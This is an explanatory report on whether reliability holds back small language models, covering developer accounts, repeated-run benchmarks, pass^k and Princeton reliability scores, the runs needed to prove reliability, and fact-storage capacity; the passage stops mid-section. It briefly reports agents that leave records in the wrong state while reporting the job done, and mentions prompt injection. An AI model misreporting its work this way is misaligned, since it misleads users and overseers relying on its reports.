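# Reliability as a limit on deploying smaller language models

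## The claim that reliability holds small models back

A small language model is one that can run on a phone or laptop, or at very low cost on a server. On many standard tests, recent small models match the scores that the largest models reached about a year earlier. But many developers who try to build products with them find them hard to use, because the models fail too often or unpredictably, or because their wrong answers sound as confident as their right ones.

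A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of text, adjusting the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to improve its predictions. The model can then answer a question, summarise a letter or write computer code by adding one short piece of text at a time. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, which ranges from under a billion to over a trillion. A larger model can store more facts from its training text but needs more memory and more computation for every word it produces.

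Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. The usual score is accuracy, the share of all questions a model answers correctly. Some wrong answers are hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that a model presents as fact. Errors matter more when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a file editor or a calendar. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured instruction, known as a tool call, and ordinary software executes it.

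### Three versions of the claim

Someone who says that reliability holds small models back may mean any of these:

- Small models fail too often. Researchers can test this by giving small and large models the same tasks and comparing error rates.
- Small models fail unpredictably or without warning. The error rate may be modest, but nobody can tell beforehand, or from the answer itself, which outputs are wrong.
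- Unreliability stops people from using small models, and does so more than missing ability, cost or the work of fitting a model into existing software.

The claim that reliability is the main bottleneck for small models is about why people decide against using them. High error rates alone don't establish it, because companies could be avoiding small models for some other reason, such as a lack of suitable hardware. Companies could also willingly use error-prone models where mistakes are easy to fix. Evidence for the claim would be cases where a small model could do the job, at an acceptable price and on available machines, but people turned it down because they could not depend on it. Laboratory tests alone cannot identify such cases, so cost figures and surveys of companies are also relevant.

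The claim also depends on distinguishing capability from reliability. Capability here means what a model can do at least some of the time under good conditions. Reliability means how consistently it does those things across runs and under changed conditions, and whether it gives warning when it is likely to fail. For example, a model that completes a task seven times in ten is capable of the task but unreliable at it.

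### Two models with the same score

Two models with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their mistakes are. In an invented example, a company tests two models on reading the amount due from 100 invoices, ten of them handwritten. Both models get 90 right. Model A reads every printed invoice correctly and misreads every handwritten one. Model B makes ten mistakes scattered at random, and on a second run it makes about ten mistakes on different invoices.

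The company can start using model A immediately. A clerk types in the handwritten invoices, and the software processes the other 90 unchecked. Model B could get any invoice wrong, so the company must either have the clerk check all 100 or accept about ten wrong payments in every hundred.

Random errors, however, can be found by repeating the run. If model B's runs are independent of each other, the company can run it twice and compare the results. Both runs will be right on about 81 invoices, and the answers will differ on nearly all of the other 19, so the clerk has to check about 19 invoices instead of 100. Running model A twice produces the same wrong amounts both times. Model A's accuracy also depends on the share of handwritten invoices. If a new supplier raises that share to 40 in 100, model A's accuracy drops to 60%, while model B's stays at 90% because its errors have nothing to do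 with handwriting.

Which model is more dependable therefore depends on what the company knows about its invoices and what checks it can afford. The score of 90 reflects neither. Researchers at Princeton University have proposed ways of measuring reliability separately from accuracy. Real models usually fall between A and B. Their errors cluster on certain inputs, but those inputs have no feature as easy to spot as handwriting.

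### What counts as small

There is no agreed size limit for a small model. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, define a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds quickly enough to serve one user. They add that, as of 2025, most models below 10 billion parameters would qualify. In *Demystifying Small Language Models for Edge Deployment*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) set a narrower range of 100 million to 5 billion parameters because they had devices such as phones and watches in mind. Models of that size are already widespread. Lu and colleagues cite the ones that Google and Samsung build into recent smartphones and that browser makers build into Chrome, Edge and Opera.

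Programmers who run models on their own computers use "small" more loosely, often for anything that fits on an expensive laptop or a gaming graphics card, which can be 20 to 40 billion parameters. The research group Epoch AI calculated the limit for two graphics cards. Storing the parameters at low precision, a technique called quantisation, takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter, so a model with 27 billion parameters fills 13.6 gibibytes (GiB) of memory. The model's working memory for a text of about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) takes another 6.6 GiB, and overhead takes about 2 GiB, so the model just fits in the 22.4 GiB on NVIDIA's RTX 4090. The newer RTX 5090 has room for about 40 billion parameters. Longer texts need more working memory. At 20,000 tokens, a typical output for the reasoning models of 2025, it grows to 15 GiB, and by the same arithmetic the RTX 5090 has room for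 only about 25 billion parameters.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to classify by size because they have two parameter counts, total and active. Such a model divides many of its parameters into groups, called "experts", and uses only a few groups for each token. One version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 has 35 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active at a time, and one version of Google's Gemma 4 has 26 billion in total and 4 billion active. Memory use depends on the total, because the computer must hold all the parameters in memory, while speed depends on the active count. Epoch AI notes that a mixture-of-experts model is higher in quality than an ordinary model with the same number of active parameters, but lower in quality than one with the same total. A result for a "3-billion-active" model is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model can do.

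Large companies also host cheap models on their own servers, such as Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Google's Gemini Flash and OpenAI's Luna, but the sizes of these models are mostly secret. Among the leading closed models in Epoch AI's data, only the GPT-4 of June 2023 has a parameter count. Tests of cheap hosted models can therefore show how reliable a low-priced model is, but not how reliability changes as the number of parameters falls.

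### What developers report

In *2025: The year in LLMs* (2025), Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely about language models, said he had got small amounts of real work out of models on his laptop and thought they had improved a great deal during the year. But he had not found one that handled tool calls reliably enough for him to trust it with a coding agent. A coding agent may need to make dozens or hundreds of these calls in one session, while the text it has to keep track of grows longer.

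In a small experiment for *Local models are not there (yet)* (2025), Simon Couch, who develops coding agents for the programming language R, asked nine models to move a few lines of code into a separate function. He thought an agent should get this routine job right almost every time. The agent had to find the right file, write the new function and replace the old lines with a call to it. Couch ran each model ten times and counted a run as a success if the program still passed its tests. The three models small enough for his laptop, with 14 to 24 billion parameters, failed all thirty runs. Results for the cheap hosted models varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well as the larger Claude model, while Gemini Flash 2.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini succeeded rarely or never.

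The laptop models' failures look more like missing ability than unreliability, although Couch presented these results as a measure of reliability. Each model failed consistently, in its own way. Mistral 3.1 described the correct steps without making the tool calls. GPT OSS 20B tried a few calls, got their format wrong and stopped. Qwen 3 14B wrote the new function but stopped before using it.

Four months later Couch repeated the test with the mixture-of-experts versions of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, and he reports in *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now* (2026) that each succeeded nine times in ten. The jump from zero is too large to be luck, but ten runs of one task are weak evidence of how dependable the new models are, because nine successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Couch acknowledges that the test also ranks models poorly,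 since the much larger GPT-5.4 succeeded only five times in ten when he set its reasoning to the minimum. In everyday use he found Gemma 4 good enough for small chores on a flight, though he had to interrupt and correct it constantly.

Later reports are similarly mixed. In *Viability of local models for coding*, Böckeler (2026) describes four weeks of trying models, most with 12 to 35 billion parameters, on two powerful laptops. The results were "hit and miss". Tool calls often failed because of small errors, such as writing "file.path" instead of "filePath", though the models could usually recover. One model produced clearly better code on the stronger laptop with the same settings, and she could only guess why.

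Errors are harder to deal with when they trigger no error message. Lewis (2026), in *Going Local*, built a time-tracking agent on a model with 3 billion active parameters. When he mistyped a project's name, the model recorded his hours under another existing project without asking which one he meant. Lewis could not tell whether the model's size, the quantisation or the software running it was to blame, so the case is weak evidence that small size causes such errors.

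Other developers think something other than reliability holds small models back. Armin Ronacher, in *Pushing Local Models With Focus And Polish* (2026), finds local models frustrating to use for reasons that have little to do with their quality. Böckeler says memory is the core constraint, since an agent needs room for at least 32,000 tokens of text on top of the model. The largest model she tried did her task much better than the others and then crashed. Goedecke argues in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* (2025) that small models "remain mostly toys" because a hosted large model does any given job so much better. If he is right, a perfectly consistent small model would still lose most of its users to a more capable one.

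Unreliability has limited the use of large models too. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), Willison recalls that until November 2025 he did not use Anthropic's coding agent every day, because he had to correct it too often for it to save him time. Claude Opus 4.5 changed that. His account supports the idea that reliability can decide whether people adopt a tool. According to *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes via Simon Willison* (2026), a summary of a talk he gave that May, local models had also begun to exceed his expectations, though he still considered them weaker than the best hosted ones.

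### The case that small models are good enough

Belcak and colleagues disagree, arguing that small models are powerful enough for most of the calls an agent makes, suit agents better than large models do, and cost less. They reason that an agent's software breaks a large job into narrow, repetitive pieces, such as extracting a date or filling in a form, and that each piece uses a fraction of what a general-purpose model can do. A small model trained further on one such piece should therefore be sufficient, and serving a model of 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one of 70 to 175 billion. For tasks that need open conversation or general reasoning, they would have the agent call a large model.

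Belcak and colleagues base part of their argument on reliability. The software around an agent expects output in one exact format, and a general-purpose model that has learned many formats will occasionally use the wrong one. They would train a small model on a single format to prevent this. They also expect that further training, or extra computation when the model is used, can make a small model as reliable as a task demands. They attribute the industry's continued preference for large models to sunk investment in data centres, reliance on general benchmarks and a lack of publicity, and do not list unreliability as a reason.

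The paper argues a position rather than reporting an experiment. Its evidence that small models suffice is mostly benchmark scores, such as an 8-billion-parameter Salesforce model beating GPT-4o at tool calling. These scores show that the models are capable, but not how often a specialised small model fails in daily use or whether anyone notices when it does.

Calvin French-Owen, a co-founder of the software company Segment, reaches a similar conclusion based on the price of hosted models. In *Small Models Have Arrived* (2026), he describes using GPT-5.6 Luna to search his email and code and to build a daily news page for a single reader. The page cost about $0.10 to produce, compared with roughly $1 using the previous generation of models. He divides business work into rare feats of brilliance and everyday work, which involves answering quickly and keeping things moving. A friend who runs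 several companies estimated that about 95% of his own work was the everyday kind. French-Owen thinks "fast/cheap/good-enough" models are adequate for everyday work, and he expects demand for them to grow rapidly.

His evidence is a few weeks of personal use and one friend's estimate, and for coding he still almost always picks the most expensive models. He also says businesses will first need better software around the models, controls on what each model may do, and protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. These are largely safeguards against a model doing the wrong thing, so his optimism about cheap models is compatible with reliability being a problem.

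The broadest evidence on his side comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in August 2025 that the best open models able to run on one gaming graphics card trail the best models of any kind by 6 to 12 months. (Anyone can download an open model, whereas a closed one is available only through its owner's service.) The average lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. It was 6.3 months on a composite index that includes both, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page had no newer estimate for a single graphics card. The closest update, from May 2026, covers open models of any size, most of them far too large for a home computer. It found that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed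 ones by four months on average.

Epoch AI cautioned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than the 2025 figure, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, a separate comparison of open models of all sizes, supports this caveat. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Even an exact figure for the lag would describe average performance, which is the same for the two invoice models.

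## How reliability is measured

A tester has to run each task several times and record which attempts succeed to tell the two invoice models apart. The usual measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Programmers use pass@k for generated code because they can run every candidate program against a set of tests and keep one that passes. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where a customer normally gets only one attempt.

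Suppose model A always solves eight of ten tasks and never solves the other two, while model B has an 80% chance of solving any task on any attempt. Both average 80%. Model A's results don't change with repetition, so its pass@4 (the chance of solving a task at least once in four attempts) and pass^4 (the chance of solving it all four times) are both 0.80. Model B's pass@4 is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 0.998, and its pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. A company that can check answers automatically and retry should therefore prefer model B, while one that needs the same request handled correctly every time should prefer model A.

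In practice testers don't know these chances and have to estimate them. If a model succeeds in c out of n runs of a task, the estimates are:

- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, so the formula for pass^k gives the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that raising the observed success rate to the power k instead gives values that are too high on average. With five runs of a task that model B solves 80% of the time, this method gives an average pass^4 of 0.52 instead of 0.41. Raising a model's overall accuracy to the power k is worse, because models A and B would then get the same result.

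### What repeated runs have found

In τ-bench, an agent handles customer requests for an online shop or an airline, using tools to look up and change records. Another language model plays the customer. A run succeeds only if the database ends in the one correct state and the customer has received the necessary information. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o fell somewhere between models A and B, handling some requests nearly every time and others erratically. Yao and colleagues left out models with 7 or 13 billion parameters because of the tasks' difficulty, so their results don't compare small models with large ones.

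*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more recent benchmark of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each model twenty times on every task.

| Model | Parameters | Average success | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | undisclosed | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion active) | 57.4% | 17.6% |
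| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Qwen3.8-27B is about the largest model that fits on an RTX 4090 graphics card. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only about 11% every time, so its results were mixed on 78% of them. This is close to model B's pattern, and it is good evidence that a model small enough for a home computer can be capable of a job without doing it reliably.

Size explains only part of the difference between models. Kimi-K3 has about a hundred times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B but was only somewhat more consistent. Qwen3.5-9B, the only model below 10 billion parameters, succeeded in 5.7% of runs, while Mistral-Large-3, with 675 billion, succeeded in 4.7%. Because pass^k can never exceed the average success rate, neither model could have a high pass^20, whatever the pattern of its failures.

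Li and colleagues also sorted the failed runs by type. In about 80% of them, averaged across models, the agent did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup. In about 10%, the agent changed a record but left it in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting that the job was done. These failures would be especially hard for a user to notice. They made up 22.5% of failures for Qwen3.5-9B, but only about 2% for both Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's o3-pro, an expensive model, had the highest share, at 27.8%.

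Comparing pass@k at different values of k can also show what further training has changed. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B by rewarding it for completed tasks, which raised its average success to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model before and after this training and found that the difference was no longer statistically significant on pass@5 and had almost vanished on pass@20. Training had apparently made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally. A small model can therefore become more reliable without becoming much more capable. The observed success rate still fell on 126 of the 507 tasks, though chance probably accounts for some of those falls.

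Other benchmarks show similar gaps. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents, scores drop by a factor of two to three between pass@3 and pass^3. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them in all five runs. When models repeated the same 50 tasks under the same conditions, the share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18% to 46%, depending on the model.

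### The Princeton measures

Repeated runs under identical conditions test a model's consistency, but not whether it still works when conditions change or gives warning when it is likely to fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) looks at how engineers treat reliability in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divides it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The paper measures these with twelve scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

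The main consistency score, outcome consistency, depends on the share p of runs in which an agent solves a task:

- outcome consistency = (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks

A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and one that it solves half the time scores 0. Model A therefore scores 1 and model B scores 0.36. As with the shortcut for pass^k, a small number of runs inflates the result. With five runs per task, model B would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, and a model with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 instead of 0.

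The other consistency scores compare the types of action an agent takes across runs, the order of those actions, and the resources it uses. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run of a task and 50,000 on another is hard to budget for, even if it gets the right answer both times.

Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The altered conditions are reworded instructions, changes in the format of data and tools, and technical faults such as a server that doesn't respond. Because the score is a ratio, a model whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% and one whose accuracy drops from 40% to 36% both get 0.9.

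For predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100, and compare its answers with the results in several ways:

- Calibration error groups the tasks by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The calibration score is 1 minus this error.
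- Discrimination takes every possible pair of one success and one failure, and gives the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. Statisticians call it AUROC. A score of 1 means that confidence separates successes from failures perfectly, while random confidence would score about 0.5.
- The Brier score squares the difference between confidence and result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) and averages the squares. Rabanser and colleagues subtract this average from 1 so that a higher score is better.

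Suppose two models each solve eight of ten tasks. The first reports 80% confidence for every answer. Its calibration is perfect and its Brier score is 0.84, but nobody can tell from its confidence which two answers are wrong. The second reports 95% on its eight successes and 30% on its two failures. Its calibration score is lower, at 0.90, but its discrimination is perfect and its Brier score is 0.98. The second model is far more useful because a company can accept its confident answers and send the other two to a clerk.

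The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule, such as refunding more than the customer paid, with how much harm the violations do:

- safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, which is measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because severe violations are rare, and an average would hide them. An agent that behaves well on 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe on the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99, which would raise almost any average. They recommend treating safety as a separate requirement.

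Averaging the remaining scores is also questionable. A reviewer on the site PREreview objected to the February 2026 draft on the grounds that the right weights depend on the application, and that if some metrics overlap, the average counts the same property twice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping the measures separate and setting a minimum for the results before testing starts.

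Rabanser and colleagues intend their scores to be independent of accuracy, but the Brier score depends on it. A perfectly calibrated model that reports the same confidence on every task scores 0.84 if it is right 80% of the time and 0.95 if it is right 95% of the time. Some of any rise in overall reliability could therefore come from higher accuracy, which makes it more striking that the rise they found was small.

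### Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out another 24 airline tasks because of errors in the benchmark. Each model attempted every task five times. Where they could, they set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero. Results still varied between runs because of effects such as rounding differences in the hardware.

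To test robustness, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways that imitated hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They also renamed data fields, changed the formats of dates and times, and injected faults into 20% of tool calls.

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour may be easier on τ-bench because it limits the agent's actions, whereas an agent searching the web can go wrong in many more ways. The dimensions of reliability also changed at different rates. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, one of the newest models in the study, lists robustness scores of 0.95 and 0.97 on the two benchmarks, but consistency scores of 0.61 and 0.84.

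Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents tended to choose similar types of action each time but take them in a different order.

Most models handled technical faults well, though the test was milder than the 20% figure suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the test software can retry a faulty call up to three times before returning an error to the agent. At the recovery rates given, only about 2% of calls end in an error. Reworded instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a completely different search.

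Newer models were better calibrated, particularly Anthropic's, but not all of them were better at distinguishing their successes from their failures (discrimination). On GAIA, most models could do this to some extent, but newer ones were no better at it than older ones. On τ-bench, discrimination improved from a very low level, but for most models, dropping the least confident answers raised accuracy no more than dropping answers at random. Every model was also overconfident on τ-bench. Someone deploying one of these agents might get a fair estimate of its overall success rate but not know which results to check.

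Recent models also broke fewer rules, and most violations were not severe. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. Two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, and different software around the models could have changed the results. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. Setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in use. The predictability scores depend on models' self-reports, and the PREreview reviewer notes that the wording of the question can affect those reports.

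### Whether smaller models are more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with model size, but that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more from run to run. If they are right, this would be evidence against the claim that small models are especially unpredictable. Larger models and reasoning models are still more reliable on average, according to the caption of the chart that breaks the scores down by type of model.

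The comparison provides little evidence about models that run on a laptop. The small models in the study are the five in its "efficient" category: GPT-4o mini, two versions of Claude Haiku and two of Gemini Flash. All five are hosted models of undisclosed size. Three of them date from 2024, compared with two of the ten larger models. Calibration and safety improved over time, so some of the larger models' apparent advantage may come from being newer.

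A model can also score well on outcome consistency by failing consistently. A model with a 5% chance of solving each task scores 0.81, while one with an 80% chance scores 0.36. The three laptop models that failed all thirty runs of Simon Couch's coding test would have received a perfect score, and the newer ones that succeeded nine times in ten would have received 0.64. Rabanser and colleagues give consistent failure as the likely reason why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions. They do not separate this effect from the effect of size, so their consistency result is weak evidence that small models are more dependable.

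Consistent failures are easier to work around than erratic ones, as with the handwritten invoices, but a model that always fails a task is no use to someone who needs it done. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore counts only repeated success as reliability, and sorts tasks into those that an agent always, sometimes or never solves. A low score can mean either that the agent is erratic or that it lacks the ability, and reporting all three groups shows which.

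### Whether high accuracy makes reliability irrelevant

One objection to measuring reliability separately from capability is that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. A model that is always right is perfectly consistent, and complete confidence in each of its answers is justified.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of a perfect model, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, and one may lose much more accuracy than the other when users reword their requests. Rabanser and colleagues also expect models to keep falling short of perfect accuracy, because researchers write harder benchmarks as models improve.

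That last point is less convincing for a small model with a narrow job. A company's invoices don't get harder over time as benchmarks do, so a model could become accurate enough at reading them that nobody needs to know how its few errors are distributed, even while it does badly on GAIA. Belcak and colleagues have this situation in mind when they propose training a small model for each narrow part of an agent's work.

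The accuracy at which a model's pattern of errors stops mattering depends on how serious an error would be and whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the February draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider whether users might tolerate an agent that is right 99% of the time even if its errors are completely unpredictable. They think not, at least where an agent acts on its own and mistakes are serious. In those cases they would want an accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it.

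If the trend reported in the draft continued in a straight line, agents would reach full reliability in about three years. The researchers expect slower progress because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take as much effort as going from 90% to 99%. Their experiment doesn't test this judgement, and they admit they could be wrong about the pace.

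### What it takes to prove high reliability

Even if a model is 99.9% reliable, its user needs many test runs to confirm it. If a model fails in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, since a model with a higher rate would produce one less than 5% of the time. For small p, this rate is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures in n runs can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below that.

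| Success rate to be shown | Runs needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

A tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to show 99.9% reliability, or about 4,700 if one run fails. In the Princeton study, the best possible result for a task was five successes in five runs, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% on that task.

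The runs must also cover enough different tasks. Milletarì and Kundu show that repeating the same tasks makes the estimate for those tasks more precise but provides no information about other tasks. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, treating all 400 runs as separate evidence gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, when the correct figure was 7.3. To show that a model reads 99.9% of a company's invoices correctly, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 different invoices, chosen at random from those the company receives. Existing benchmarks are far too small for this. A perfect score on all 165 GAIA questions would show only that the failure rate on similar questions is probably below 1.8%.

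Small models are cheaper to test because each run costs so little. But someone still has to establish the right answer for each of the 3,000 invoices, which costs the same for a model of any size. The test is cheapest where software can check the results or the company already has thousands of old invoices with the correct amounts on file.

A narrow job also makes the result easier to interpret. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability must define failure, specify the conditions of use and supply evidence for both. They consider average success the least informative evidence because it hides how severe the failures are and whether they occur together. A company can define failure and the conditions of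 use for a model that only reads invoices. Rabanser and colleagues concede that nobody can yet do this for a general agent, which may encounter any web page or request, and they describe their own scores as a working substitute.

Such evidence is valid only for the system the company tested. Pan and colleagues say that any change to the model, prompt or tools requires retesting whatever it affects. A company that runs a small model on its own computers can decide when to make such changes, whereas providers of hosted models may update them on their own schedule.

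## What a model loses when it is made smaller

Replacing a large model with a small one weakens some abilities far more than others. Small models have improved quickly on tests of reasoning, but open models released in mid-2026 recalled about as many obscure facts as models of the same size from 2023. Weaker recall matters little if a company uses a small model to read invoices, because the amounts are on the page, but it can be a serious problem if the model has to answer customers' questions from memory.

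### Why facts take more room than skills

A skill can often be a short rule that covers many cases. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, but a model that has learned how to multiply doesn't need to store any of their products. The year a museum opened doesn't follow from any rule, so the model has to store it or guess.

Researchers measure in bits how much storage a fact needs. One bit can distinguish two equally likely possibilities, and each additional bit doubles that number, so n possibilities require log₂ n bits. If a museum is equally likely to have opened in any of 500 years, storing the correct year takes about 9 bits. General knowledge can reduce this somewhat, for example by ruling out 1600 for a railway museum, but the model must still store whatever it cannot work out.

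### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people to find out how many facts a model can hold. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They picked the details at random, except for the place of work, which followed from the employer. A birth date had 67,200 possible values, or about 16 bits of information, and a whole biography held about 47 bits. They then calculated the smallest number of bits each model must contain to reproduce the biographies as accurately as it did.

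Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, but only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, usually in varied wording. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, obtained with a different method. They trained models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. A model that has memorised a sequence gives it a high probability, and a compression program can use that probability to write the sequence in fewer bits. The total saving is the amount memorised, and it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the parameters at 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83.

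The two estimates measure different things, which may explain the gap. Morris and colleagues counted anything that helped to reproduce the data, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model can use to answer questions. The figure also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter when small models had to memorise random labels, although it describes this as what the models achieved, not the most they could hold.

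For a model with 3 billion parameters, the two main estimates give:

- 3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes
- 3 billion × 3.6 bits = 10.8 billion bits, or 1.35 gigabytes

These are upper limits, because a real model needs some of its parameters for grammar and skills, and most facts appear in its training data far fewer than 1,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so even a perfectly trained 3-billion-parameter model might not hold all of it.

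Useless training text lowers the limit further. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if the facts were seen 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 if they were seen 1,000 times. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting a website's name at the start of each of its pages. These results suggest that choosing and labelling training text can partly make up for a model's small size.

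Developers train small models on far more text than the models could memorise. Morris and colleagues describe a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes. If each parameter holds 2 to 3.6 bits, the model could store 2 to 3.6 gigabytes. In their experiments on real text, models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, then began to replace those passages with general patterns. A smaller model reaches its capacity sooner, which would explain why it can match a larger model's skills while losing particular facts.

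### A test of obscure facts

Bojie Li (2026), chief scientist of Pine AI, tested this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* on models that people use in practice. He assembled 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity, taking the easier ones mainly from GPT-5 and the harder ones from Wikidata and records of computer scientists' publications. He sorted them using six reference models of increasing size, assigning each question to the tier of the smallest model that answered it correctly.

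| Tier | Reference model | Example | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway | 7 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 14 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | Year Hunan Normal University was founded | 28 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | Year Lawrence Heritage State Park was founded | 30 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | Year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded | 22 points |
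| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | Year the Museu da Misericórdia was founded | 8 points |
| 7 | None | Country where Tadekho Hill is located | 2 points |

The last column comes from 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Averaged over the tiers, each tenfold increase in size added 15.9 percentage points of accuracy. A model with 3 billion parameters would score about 16 points lower than one with 30 billion, and about 32 points lower than one with 300 billion. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91).

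Model size made the most difference in the middle tiers. On the third tier, models below 1 billion parameters scored close to zero, while the largest open models scored up to 97%. Size mattered less for the easiest and hardest questions, since almost any model can name the capital of Norway and hardly any can say where Tadekho Hill is.

Letting a model reason before answering raised accuracy by only 2.3 points on average. The benefit was largest in the third and fourth tiers and disappeared in the seventh. Reasoning apparently helps a model retrieve a fact only if the model has already stored it.

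For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters did, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. A model with 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones should therefore recall facts more like an ordinary 35-billion-parameter model than a 3-billion-parameter one.

How often a fact appears in text matters more than how famous its subject is. For the most prominent places and institutions in the test, models correctly answered 73% of questions about names but only 47% of questions about founding years. Li's explanation is that thousands of pages mention a famous bridge by name but few give the year it opened. Models also gave wrong answers to 37% to 47% of questions about founding years, compared with less than 1% of questions about capital cities, because they can guess any plausible year.

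### Faulty scoring and faulty questions

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, drew attention mainly for its estimates of closed models' sizes, including 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. For *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis with Li's code and found two serious problems.

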